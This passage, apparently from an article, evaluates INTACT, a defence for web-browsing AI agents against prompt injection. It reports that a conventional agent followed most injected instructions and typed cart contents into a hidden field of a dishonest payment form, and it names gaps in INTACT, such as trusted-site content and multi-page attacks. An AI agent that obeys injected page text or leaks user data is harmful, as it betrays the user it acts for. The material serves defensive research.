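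Finally, ordinary code checks each proposed step. It rejects a click on an element that can't be clicked and prompts the user for approval before the agent acts on anything that belongs to another company.

To test INTACT, Iqbal put one attack on each of 1,091 saved copies of real pages. He used a model that he had instructed to obey injections and compared INTACT with a conventional agent that read the whole page at once:

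| Type of attack | Conventional agent followed it | Got through INTACT's planner |
|---|---|---|
| Text tells the agent to act on another element | 404 of 545 | 8 of 545 |
| Attacker's own form asks the agent to click or type in it | 393 of 546 | 132 of 546 |
| All attacks | 73.1% | 12.8% |

INTACT's 12.8% in the last column counts attacks that could at most trigger a request for the user's permission, not attacks that INTACT carried out. The conventional agent had no such check.

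The second type of attack was more successful because the model was processing the attacker's own element when it chose an action. In most of these cases, it tried to click a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form, which a user might well approve. But the conventional agent copied data from elsewhere on the page into the attacker's form in 345 cases, and INTACT never did, because its model had no access to that data while processing the form. In one case, the model correctly guessed a single word from the surrounding sentence.

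In Iqbal's example, a shop displays a dishonest payment company's card form in a frame, and the company adds a field outside the visible area that asks for the names of the items in the cart. The conventional agent entered the card details, then typed the item names into the hidden field. INTACT's plan included only the card details, and INTACT needed the user's permission to enter them because the form belonged to a company other than the shop.

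Limiting what the model sees also made it worse at some tasks. With no attack present, a second model judged whether each plan had chosen the right elements. It rated 56.2% of INTACT's plans as appropriate, against 59.3% of the conventional agent's, and 10% as inappropriate, about twice the conventional agent's share. It couldn't decide about the rest. On 3.7% of tasks, only the conventional plan was rated appropriate.

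These ratings are of plans that Iqbal didn't have the agents carry out, and the model that judged the plans had also made them. But the design certainly prevents the model from finding the cheapest item, because it sees one price at a time and can't compare them.

INTACT was also slow, taking a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, against 2.5 seconds for the conventional agent, because it made 55 calls to the model instead of one. The cost per task rose only from about 0.2 to 0.45 cents. Iqbal estimates that running many of the calls at once would cut the delay to about 12.5 seconds, but he hasn't built that version.

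The number of permission requests seems manageable. In 979 of the 1,091 tasks, INTACT would not have asked the user anything. About half of the other 112 involved a cookie notice supplied by another company. In 22 of the 112, INTACT wrongly classified a site's own second domain as external.

INTACT assumes that the website is honest and trusts whatever the site's own server delivers. That server also delivers the emails in webmail and the comments on Reddit, so INTACT would apparently trust those too. Showing the elements one at a time would still stop an email from directing the agent to another button, but the agent might follow a link in the email without asking the user.

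INTACT also covers only the page where the agent is planning. Iqbal excludes attacks that spread over several pages, such as Brave's attack through Reddit and Gmail and the leaks between sites in the June 2026 tests. A browser could combine INTACT with labels like SOPGuard's to cover these attacks too, but it would then have to ask for permission in more situations.
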